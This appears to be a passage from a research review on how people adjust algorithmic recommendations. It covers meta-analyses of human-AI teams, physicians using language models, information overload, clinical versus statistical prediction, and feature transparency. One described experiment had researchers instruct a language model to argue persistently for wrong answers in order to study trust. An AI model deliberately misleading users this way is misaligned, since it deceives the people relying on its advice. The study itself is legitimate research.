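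Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. They could use the model alone, use their own judgement alone, or adjust the model's forecasts, which some people could do freely and others only within limits.

| Method chosen for the last ten forecasts | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 |
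| Model with free changes | 20.25 |
| Own judgement alone | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so the differences in the table partly reflect who chose each one. A better comparison is between everyone who was offered limited changes and everyone who was offered free changes, whatever they chose. Those offered limited changes made smaller errors, so the limit itself probably helped.

The first experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much weight people gave their own opinion when they could adjust the model's forecasts freely. People who forecast without seeing the model's numbers differed from them by 18.7 percentiles on average. People who saw the numbers and could use them freely differed by 8.2. This is consistent with people keeping about 44 percent of the distance between their own opinion and the recommendation, which corresponds to a weight on advice of about 0.56. The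 estimate is rough because it compares different groups and assumes that seeing the recommendation first did not change what people thought. It suggests that people who could adjust freely gave a large weight to their own judgement, which was much less accurate than the model.

In Sele and Chugunova's later Swiss study, most participants chose the algorithm even under full delegation, whereas only a minority did so in the first two of the 2018 experiments. But participants in the 2018 experiments had to give up their own forecasts to use the algorithm, while the Swiss participants only had to turn down a stranger's.

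### How typical the loss is

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. To combine results from tasks with different scoring systems, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the alternative it was compared with.

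| Person with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of person and AI, all results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, where AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better of the two, where the person did better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
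| Better of the two, creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether that was the person or the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall may also be better at judging when to trust it.

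They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and participant pool, and an AI system with the same accuracy, 73 percent. People alone correctly identified 55 percent of hotel reviews as real or fake, and with the AI they reached 69 percent, still below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either alone. The explanation is plausible, but tasks that people do well may also differ in other ways, such as how easily people can spot the AI's mistakes.

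In the student task, the model was more accurate than unaided people, so the pooled results suggest that free adjustment would reduce accuracy. They are less informative about the size of the loss, because about 85 percent of them come from choices between fixed options and at most about 15 percent involve numerical adjustments. The results also vary greatly. In the comparison with the better of the person or the model alone, nearly 98 percent of the variation reflects something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

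The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination when person and AI are about equally good. The standard is whichever scored higher in the experiment, so luck tends to raise it. This cannot explain a loss as large as −0.54 when the AI was clearly ahead, but it may account for part of the overall −0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

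### Whether feedback would change the result

Sele and Chugunova's participants never found out how well they were doing, which is common in such experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined what opportunities participants had to learn in the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session with 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which people found out the correct answers.

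The combination of person and AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone when people received feedback (g = 0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its output (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Feedback made no detectable difference when there were no explanations. One interpretation is that explanations give people something to check, and people learn from feedback which explanations to believe.

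None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the ten papers could differ from the others in ways unrelated to learning. The finding for feedback with explanations is based on only 24 of the 370 results.

Feedback may not have been enough to correct the student forecasts. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment learned their average error after ten forecasts, and those who then chose free adjustment still did worse than those who left the model's forecasts unchanged. People can learn little from an average error because it does not show which adjustments were mistaken. Even with case-by-case feedback, they learn slowly when outcomes are hard to predict. If a reviewer raises a recommendation from 60 to 68 and the student turns out to be at the 85th percentile, the reviewer may have noticed something real or may have been lucky. Berger and colleagues themselves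 expect less learning when feedback is noisy or the useful features are missing.

### Newer AI systems

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older systems that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

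People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. The loss remains but shrinks to −0.20 when eight experiments with unusual results are left out, so its size is uncertain. Losses were smaller, or gains larger, when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the work isn't divided this way when a reviewer checks a finished recommendation.

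The automated method could have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company repeat samples of the work. Its decisions matched 90 percent of those made from abstracts and 83 percent of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the sample of extracted data. These checks are reassuring but small. The analysis also combines measures as different as speed, accuracy and creativity, so it cannot give the expected loss for someone reviewing numerical recommendations.

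Researchers have repeatedly compared doctors with and without a language model. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent for physicians with the model and 74 percent for those with conventional resources, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

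Later experiments found larger benefits for doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a language model assessed each case independently. The model then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 percent when the model gave its opinion first and 82 percent when the clinician did, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from the two combined workflows. A wider review of clinical studies, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that doctors with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though it described the evidence as highly uncertain.

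### When doctors accept and resist a model's answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, and recorded their answers before and after advice. After answering each question, the physician saw the answer of CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. The physician judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own.

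The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they switched to CORA's answer 64.3 percent of the time when only CORA was right and kept their own 64.6 percent of the time when only they were right.

The article's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, about 5 percentage points more than the physicians who had its help. By resisting CORA, physicians kept 31 right answers that it would have changed to wrong ones, but they also kept 61 wrong answers that it would have corrected. CORA was right much more often than the physicians when they disagreed, so with this degree of skill at telling good advice from bad, they lost more right answers by resisting than they saved.

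The physicians relied heavily on the citations. When they thought that at least one source supported a correct answer, they adopted it 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent otherwise. They were also swayed by apparent support for wrong answers. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's mistake, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to recognise as wrong. Even so, showing people supporting evidence does not appear to guarantee that they will review recommendations better.

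### Learning whether to trust a language model

Experiments with language models also provide more direct evidence on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the correct answer in each of the first four conversations with some participants, and always for the wrong answer with others.

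When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model later persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful model 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so people who had just heard four wrong arguments in a row were no more sceptical than people who had heard four right ones.

In one of the four experiments, Jones and colleagues varied both feedback and the model's helpfulness. This provides some of the experimental evidence that Berger and colleagues' analysis lacks. But an adviser that is always right or always wrong is unusually easy to learn about. Reviewers of a real system must work out which of its recommendations are wrong, which is harder. If they trusted the system less overall, they would reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

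The experiments also give more reason to doubt that people make bad adjustments because they distrust machines. In the fourth experiment, participants followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. They relied heavily on the models from the start, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

### Conversation and one-way advice

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people can improve on a language model. It analyses 667 people's answers to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71 percent of the time. People who could converse with GPT-4o did better than both. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39 percent alone, improved people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions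 that the model could not answer alone, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers.

The advantage over GPT-4o depends on how one measures the model's performance alone. The data come from ChatBench, and Kong and colleagues, analyzing the same dataset, found that GPT-4o alone did slightly better than people working with it. The two analyses may have used different questions or different ways of prompting the model.

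Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to experiments from 2021 in which 1,621 people received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not reply. In these experiments, by contrast, people gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right, and they captured only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement available to someone who always knew whether to follow it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone.

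Most reviewers of automated recommendations are closer to the second situation. Someone who receives a salary figure or a risk score usually can't ask the algorithm what would change its answer, or tell it a fact it lacks. Conversation may explain part of the difference between the two datasets. But the datasets also involve different questions, different people and AI systems from different years, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a reviewer would gain from talking to the system.

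## How many pieces of information a person can combine

Sele and Chugunova's worry about feature-rich systems depends on whether human capacity means the number of items a person can hold in memory, the number they can reason about together, or the number they actually pay attention to.

### Memory, reasoning and attention

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven unrelated items, such as digits or words. He counted in chunks, which are units a person already knows. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are six chunks to a small child and two to an adult who recognises the agencies. In 2001 Nelson Cowan put the limit closer to four chunks for people who cannot rehearse or group the items. The number is still open to dispute. In *On perfect working-memory performance with large numbers of items* (2011), Thiele, Pratte and Rouder defended models with three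 or four memory slots against a 2009 experiment in which people seemed to remember many simple items perfectly. They argued that the test display had revealed the answers.

Memory limits matter less to a reviewer whose screen keeps every feature in view. Anyone with a pencil can apply a formula that adds up 40 features one at a time. Working out how features change one another's effects is much harder.

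In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students who had experience with bar charts to complete sentences describing patterns in charts of invented data. For example, a chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable might change how much flavour affects this preference. Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four. A typical comment on the four-variable problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). With five variables, participants did no better than guessing.

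By this standard, even the nine facts in a student's profile are too many to consider jointly, since they form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. Forty features form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. But if most features affect the outcome separately, a person can consider them one at a time and lose little accuracy.

People may also ignore much of what is on the screen. To find out how much, researchers have an expert judge many cases and then fit a formula that predicts the expert's judgements from the features. The weights in the formula show which features influenced the expert. In a 1972 experiment described in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), stock-market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities from facts such as dividend yield, and then explained how they had weighed each fact. The CIA chapter cites at least eight such studies and concludes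 that the fitted formulas describe experts' judgements better than the experts' own explanations do. Experts believe they weigh many factors, but a few account for most of their judgements. The method may understate how many they use, because when two features rise and fall together, it is hard to tell from the formula which one the expert relied on.

### Handicappers and clinicians

If people use only a few features, longer lists should help them little. In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described an experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers, who predict races from horses' past performances. Each handicapper chose the 5 variables they would most want to know from a list of 88, then the 10, 20 and 40. They then predicted the top five horses in each of 40 real races, with all names removed. They predicted each race four times, with more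 of their chosen variables each time.

Collins gives some of the percentages in *Additional information*. With 5 variables, the handicappers picked the winner in 17 percent of races and expected to pick it in 19 percent. Guessing among the ten horses would have succeeded in 10 percent. Their accuracy was still 17 percent with 10 variables and with 40, but they expected 24 percent with 10 and more than 30 percent with 40. Slovic reported that accuracy with 20 variables was also no better than with 5.

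Three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. These differences may be due to chance, because 17 percent of 40 races is only about seven winners, and a few lucky picks could move someone from one group to another. When the handicappers judged races a second time, their rankings often changed, and changed more when they had more information.

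Stuart Oskamp found a similar pattern in clinical judgement in 1965. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates read a four-part case file about one man, with each part covering a later period of his life. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Each had five options, so guessing would have scored 20 percent on average.

| Parts of the file read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
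|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | 28% | 53% |

All 32 people judged the same man, so their accuracy might have differed with another case. The rise in confidence has more support. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three later studies in which extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. The paper suggests that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use what they learn. A longer display might therefore encourage reviewers to make bolder adjustments without better grounds, but none of these experiments included a recommendation to adjust.

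More information can improve accuracy. In three studies reported in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (2013), people who collected more information made better estimates. But participants had some control over how much they collected, so those who collected more may also have been more careful in other ways. Even a little extra information can reduce accuracy. Collins describes a 2007 study in which people predicting basketball results became less accurate when they saw the teams' names as well as their statistics. Two names are unlikely to overload anyone, but they may have drawn attention away from the statistics.

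The handicappers' accuracy may have stayed flat because they failed to use valuable information, or because the other 35 variables added little to the first 5. Fitting a statistical model to the same variables would help to distinguish these explanations by showing how much the extra 35 improved predictions.

### Predicting reoffending from short and long descriptions

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked 400 online participants to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Participants saw a few facts about each defendant and learned after each prediction whether it was correct. Their predictions were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program used in American courts.

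In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) ran new experiments with 645 participants and got similar results under similar conditions. Using two other sets of records, they also varied how much they told participants. Short descriptions gave a person's age, gender and number of past arrests, while long ones gave age, gender and a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as criminal history and substance use. Lin and colleagues fitted statistical models to the same facts.

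The long descriptions barely changed participants' accuracy. The models' yes-or-no predictions hardly improved either, because few people in these records had a better-than-even chance of reoffending, and "no" was nearly always the best answer. Participants and models generally ranked people by risk about equally well from short descriptions. Long descriptions improved the models' rankings but not the participants'.

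The table shows what share of all reoffenders were in the half of each group ranked as riskier, when the rankings were based on long descriptions. A random ranking would put 50 percent of reoffenders in that half.

| Source of the ranking | 1,954 people on probation | 311 people under correctional supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R, an existing risk checklist | 74% | 62% |
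| Lin and colleagues' model | 80% | 66% |

Participants fell behind the models because the models made better use of the extra facts. The longer descriptions did not make participants noticeably worse, so this was not information overload. The result supports part of Sele and Chugunova's conjecture, since the gap between person and algorithm grew as the algorithm gained useful features. But participants made their own predictions without seeing the models' predictions, so the experiment did not test whether they would have adjusted those predictions badly.

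The comparison also favoured the models because they had learned from the outcomes of past cases, while the participants in the ranking comparison were laypeople who received no feedback. But every fact in the long descriptions was relevant, and people might do worse with real case files, which contain distractions.

People can predict less accurately than a model even when they have only a few facts. In one set of records, only 11 percent of defendants were arrested again for a violent crime. Lin and colleagues told participants this figure, but those without feedback still predicted so many arrests that they were right only 60 percent of the time. They would have been right 89 percent of the time if they had predicted no arrest for every defendant. Participants who received feedback were right 83 percent of the time. Scientific American reported that researchers who had worked on the 2018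 study contested Lin and colleagues' results.

### Why simple formulas match or beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 41 studies that also found statistical methods reliably more accurate.

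One reason is that people weigh the same facts differently from case to case. Suppose a judgement is the sum of a steady part, which applies the person's usual weights, and random variation unrelated to the outcome. Then

correlation of judgement with outcome = correlation of steady part with outcome × consistency

where consistency is the correlation between the judgement and its steady part. If the steady part has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and consistency is 0.8, the person's judgements have a correlation of only 0.4. A formula that copied the person's usual weights would reach 0.5.

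In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, and the formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas that gave every feature the same weight often predicted better than experts. Formulas can therefore predict well without precise weights, as long as someone chooses sensible features and uses the same weights in every case.

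Inconsistency can also make a long list of features harmful. For example, suppose an outcome depends on 40 independent features, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Five features have a weight of 1, and the other 35 have a weight of 0.2. A person gives each feature the right weight on average, but that weight varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Using a feature adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the person's average squared error. Ignoring it adds the square of its true weight, which is 1 for a major feature and 0.04 for a minor one. A person who uses only the five major features has an error of 5 × 0.09 + 35 × 0.04 = 1.85, compared with 40 × 0.09 = 3.6 for a person who uses all 40. A formula with the correct weights could use every feature without adding any error.

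The same variation in how a reviewer weighs information makes adjustments worse, because some of them will reflect only the reviewer's mood. But a reviewer sometimes has a good reason to depart from their usual weights, such as learning that the person whose behavior they are predicting has a broken leg.

### When attention has a cost

Ignoring some features may be a sensible way to save time and effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) analyse this possibility in *Human and Machine* with a rational-inattention model, in which a person decides how much to find out by weighing the benefit against the effort. In the model, the machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and absorbing it takes no effort.

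In a simple version, the person chooses between approving and rejecting an application. A correct decision is worth 1, and the cost of attention is λ times the amount of uncertainty it removes. From the choice probabilities in Boyacı and colleagues' proofs, it follows that a person who looks into a case should continue until their confidence reaches

θ = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

A person who is already more confident than θ should decide without looking. The threshold θ is 75 percent when λ is 0.91, and rises to 95 percent when attention takes less effort and λ is 0.34.

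Suppose 20 percent of applications deserve approval, and an application must pass two checks to deserve it. The machine performs the first check perfectly, and half of the applications pass. The person can reject the other half immediately. Of those that pass, 40 percent deserve approval, and the person decides how closely to examine each one. The table measures effort in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

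| Situation | Correct decisions | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attention, no machine | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Costly attention, with machine | 87.5% | 3.75% | 8.75% | 0.08 |
| Cheap attention, no machine | 95% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 0.44 |
| Cheap attention, with machine | 97.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.34 |

When examining applications takes a lot of effort and there is no machine, the person rejects them all unread, because they are already 80 percent sure that rejection is right. The machine narrows the applications to a smaller group in which approval is plausible enough to justify a closer look. The person therefore works harder and makes more correct decisions, but also approves some applications by mistake. When examining applications takes little effort, the machine mostly replaces work the person would have done anyway.

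Boyacı and colleagues prove that these effects hold generally in their main model. Machine input always raises overall accuracy, but it may increase one type of error, such as false approvals. It can also increase the person's effort, and does so when they are under the most strain, for example from time pressure or multitasking.

The model can also explain why a reviewer might approve everything. If 80 percent of the applications that passed the machine's check deserved approval, a person with a threshold of 75 percent would approve all of them without reading further, missing any private information they could have found.

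These theoretical predictions assume a person who allocates attention perfectly. Higher accuracy is guaranteed only under the paper's assumptions, and an appendix describes conditions under which machine input lowers accuracy. In practice, people may stop looking at the wrong moment. If their confidence rises faster than their accuracy, as Tsai and colleagues found, they will reach the threshold too early.

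### Experts who need only a few cues

A person who recognises a pattern may not need to consider many separate features. Ruscio (2006) describes how expert Scrabble players spend years learning up to 160,000 words and building connections among them, so that they can find words quickly during play. An experienced doctor may likewise see six symptoms as one familiar illness, which takes up a single chunk of memory. But Scrabble players can check immediately whether a word is valid. Many reviewers never learn whether an adjustment was right, so their sense of recognition may be less reliable even if it is just as strong.

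Experts also save effort by looking for particular facts. The CIA chapter describes research on medical diagnosis that found little relationship between how thoroughly doctors collected information and how accurate they were. Medical students who said they aimed to be thorough were less accurate than average, perhaps because forming and testing hypotheses makes the search more efficient. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who finds an error in one major feature, such as an apartment's floor area, may do more good than one who reads 30 minor features.

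In some tasks, a few features carry most of the useful information. Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula using only age and number of past convictions was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which they describe as using 137 features. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people generally ranked risk about as well as the models when both had only short descriptions. A reviewer may therefore know most of what matters even when the system uses many more features.

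An organisation could check how much of the algorithm's useful information its reviewers miss by training a second model on only the features they use, and comparing that model's errors with those of the full system. If the errors were nearly the same, the reviewers would be missing little, although they could still make recommendations worse by weighing those few features inconsistently.

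## Adjusting without knowing what the algorithm has used

A reviewer can know most of what matters about a case and still adjust the recommendation badly, because they may not know which of those facts the algorithm has already used. Suppose an algorithm prices an apartment at €300,000. The reviewer knows that, compared with an average kitchen and an average street, the apartment's new kitchen adds €15,000 to its value and its noisy street subtracts €20,000. If the algorithm used both facts, the reviewer should change nothing. If it used neither, they should subtract €5,000. If it used only the street, they should add €15,000, and if it used only the kitchen, they should subtract €20,000.

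The reviewer knows the same things about the apartment in all four situations. If the four are equally likely, the best adjustment, even for an ideal reasoner, is to subtract €2,500, which reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about €12,700 to €12,500. With a list of the algorithm's features, the reviewer could remove the error completely.

Without the list, a reviewer may take off €20,000 for noise that the algorithm has already allowed for, and so count the street noise twice. A reviewer may also neglect private information by leaving the price alone, on the assumption that a sophisticated system must know about the kitchen. Sele and Chugunova worry that reviewers of feature-rich systems will have only limited information. Their worry therefore applies to reviewers' uncertainty about which of their own facts are new to the algorithm, as well as to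 the facts reviewers cannot see.

Reviewers of automated recommendations often have to guess whether the algorithm has already used the information they have. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) cites several earlier studies in which decision-makers did not clearly understand what information was available to the algorithm. Investors faced a similar problem long before automated recommendations. *Did You See What I Saw?* (Kwasnica, Velthuis and Williams, 2019) points out that an investor can learn about a company directly, for example by reading its accounts or using its products, and can also observe signs of what other investors believe. An investor who reads good news and then sees an optimistic forecast has to guess whether the forecaster read the same news.

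### One public feature and one private feature

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a version of the problem with only two features. A reviewer forecasts the demand for a product. The algorithm and the reviewer both know the product's public feature, but only the reviewer knows its private feature. In the experiments, demand followed the formula

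demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature + noise

The algorithm used only the public feature. An algorithm that has learned from past sales does not treat a missing feature as zero, because the effect of a typical private feature is already part of the sales it learned from. Suppose, to invent a number, that the private feature averages 40 and is unrelated to the public one. The best forecast from the public feature alone is then

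recommendation = 131 + 0.75 × 40 + 1.6 × public feature = 161 + 1.6 × public feature

and the correct adjustment is 0.75 × (private feature − 40). The reviewer should add 3 for a product whose private feature is 44, and 30 for one whose private feature is 80. Private information is therefore worth little for some products and a lot for others, even though the reviewer always has the same kind of fact.

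Balakrishnan and colleagues hypothesised that people instead make their own forecast and average it with the recommendation, using the same weights for every product. This is naive advice weighting, which Love and colleagues had found in judgements about colours.

A person's own forecast includes the private feature, but it also includes any mistakes the person makes about the public one. Suppose the reviewer thinks each unit of the public feature adds 1.2 to demand when it really adds 1.6, and gets everything else right. Two invented products, both with a public feature of 50, then look like this:

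| | Private feature of 44 | Private feature of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 241 | 241 |
| Reviewer's own forecast | 224 | 251 |
| Even average of the two | 232.5 | 246 |
| Best possible forecast | 244 | 271 |

For the product with a private feature of 44, the recommendation was only 3 too low, but averaging lowers it by 8.5, so the reviewer follows the algorithm too loosely. For the other product, the recommendation was 30 too low and averaging raises it by only 5, so the reviewer follows the algorithm too closely.

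In both columns, the best forecast lies outside the interval between the recommendation and the reviewer's own forecast. For the product with a private feature of 80, the recommendation of 241 is 30 too low because it leaves out the private feature, and the reviewer's forecast of 251 is 20 too low because of the mistake about the public feature, so no average of the two can reach the best forecast of 271. To get there, the reviewer would have to raise the recommendation by 30, even though their own forecast is only 10 above it. That would feel more like ignoring both opinions than compromising between them.

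The best forecast sometimes lies between the two. If the reviewer had overestimated the effect of the public feature by 20 units of demand instead of underestimating it, their own forecast would have been 291, and a weight of 0.6 on it would have given exactly 271. But the reviewer would have to know the size and direction of their mistake to choose that weight, and if they knew that, they could simply correct it.

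### Why one weight cannot suit every product

Call the correct adjustment d and the reviewer's mistake about the public feature m. The reviewer's own forecast differs from the recommendation by d + m, so a reviewer who gives their own forecast a weight of w changes the recommendation by w(d + m). The remaining error is

d − w(d + m) = (1 − w)d − wm

The reviewer leaves out a share 1 − w of the private information and lets in a share w of the mistake. If d and m are unrelated and average zero, the average squared error is (1 − w)²D + w²M, where D and M are the average squares of d and m. This has the same form as the error in the example with 40 features. The weight that makes it smallest is

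w = D / (D + M)

so the right weight depends on how much the private information matters. Suppose the correct adjustment is typically 3 for low-value products and 30 for high-value ones, and the reviewer's mistakes are typically 20 in either direction. D is then 9 or 900, and M is 400. The table gives the average squared error, leaving out the noise that nobody could predict.

| Products under review | Best constant weight on own forecast | Error on low-value products | Error on high-value products |
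|---|---|---|---|
| All low-value | 0.02 | 9 | – |
| All high-value | 0.69 | – | 277 |
| Half of each | 0.53 | 115 | 310 |

A reviewer who sees only low-value products can do well by practically ignoring their own forecast, and one who sees only high-value products does fairly well by relying on it. If half the products are of each kind, the best constant weight on the reviewer's forecast is too high for low-value products and too low for high-value ones. The error on low-value products is then almost 13 times what it would be if the reviewer left the recommendations unchanged.

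Naive advice weighting can still achieve complementarity, meaning that the combined forecast is more accurate than either the person's or the algorithm's. Across the mixed set, its average squared error is about 213, compared with 454 for the recommendations alone and 400 for the reviewer's own forecasts. However, the reviewer would have had no error if they had added the effect of the private feature to the recommendation.

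### Testing for a constant weight

The same reasoning gives a way to detect a constant weight. Balakrishnan and colleagues showed online participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Private information had low value for every product in one condition and high value for every product in another. The mixed condition included both kinds of product.

A person who gives the private feature a constant weight has to compromise when the set of products is mixed, while a person who weighs it correctly for each product is unaffected by the rest of the set. Prediction error was 20 to 61 percent higher in the mixed condition, which fits a constant weight. A mixed set might also be harder for other reasons, such as being more confusing to learn from. But a constant weight also predicts that people will stay too close to the algorithm when their private information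 is valuable and stray too far when it isn't, and Balakrishnan and colleagues report this bias.

The bias may be only partial, with participants changing their weights from product to product but much less than they should have. Some averaging is also reasonable, because a participant who does not know whether the recommendation already reflects the private feature has good reason to adjust by less than its full effect, as with the kitchen and the noisy street. The first experiment alone therefore cannot show how much of the extra error came from a habit of averaging and how much from uncertainty about the algorithm's inputs.

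### Telling reviewers which features the algorithm uses

The second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling participants which features the algorithm uses without showing how it combines them. Feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25 percent, and participants became better at judging how to adjust the algorithm's recommendations.

The two invented products show why such a small piece of information can help so much. Once reviewers know that the algorithm has used the public feature, they don't need to estimate its effect themselves, so they can keep their mistake about it out of the final forecast. They only have to estimate the effect of the private feature, and a rough estimate is enough. A reviewer who thinks each unit is worth 0.5, when it is actually worth 0.75, would add 2 to one recommendation and 20 to the other. These adjustments leave errors of 1 and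 10, whereas averaging leaves errors of 11.5 and 25.

Reviewers who know which feature the algorithm is missing also need some idea of that feature's typical value, because the algorithm has in effect assumed it. A private feature of 80 contributes 0.75 × 80 = 60 to demand, but the recommendation already includes 30 for an average product. A reviewer who adds the full 60 will forecast 301, which is 30 too high and as large an error as leaving the recommendation alone.

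In the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues used an intervention to steer people away from averaging and towards adjusting the recommendation only for their private information. Prediction error fell by 34 percent. This figure and the 25 percent come from different experiments, so the difference between them does not measure what the intervention adds to feature transparency. Still, the result suggests that people can learn to adjust recommendations better without becoming better forecasters. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* extends this idea with a method in which people state only how much the algorithm should adjust for what they alone know.

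The experiments used only two features, which a reviewer can easily consider, so they separate the effect of not knowing the algorithm's inputs from the effect of having many inputs. Participants still made large avoidable errors. This supports the first half of Sele and Chugunova's conjecture more directly than their own experiment does, because their participants had the same nine facts as the model. The experiments don't show how the loss would grow with more features.

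### Other evidence for fixed weights

Fixed weights also appear in theories of how people respond to non-numerical recommendations. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) models people who receive an AI recommendation without knowing the data-generating process (DGP) that produced it. The recommendation might be just "Over 21", which a person could take to mean that someone has at least a 50 percent chance of being over 21.

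In the paper's main fixed-weight model, people find the belief closest to their own that agrees with the verdict, then move a fixed share of the way towards it. Someone who had put the chance at 30 percent would move towards 50 percent. With a weight of 0.6 on the AI they would end at 42 percent, and with 0.9 at 48 percent. Someone who had put the chance at 70 percent would not move, because their belief already agrees with the verdict.

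A more flexible version lets people differ in how much they think the verdict conveys, so one person might take "Over 21" to mean a chance of at least 60 percent. If the AI gives an exact probability instead of a verdict, the fixed-weight model becomes the constant average that Balakrishnan and colleagues describe. A rival model lets the weight vary by recommendation, but even that would not be enough for a reviewer whose private information varies between cases with the same recommendation. The two products in the earlier example both had a recommendation of 241 but needed adjustments of 3 and 30.

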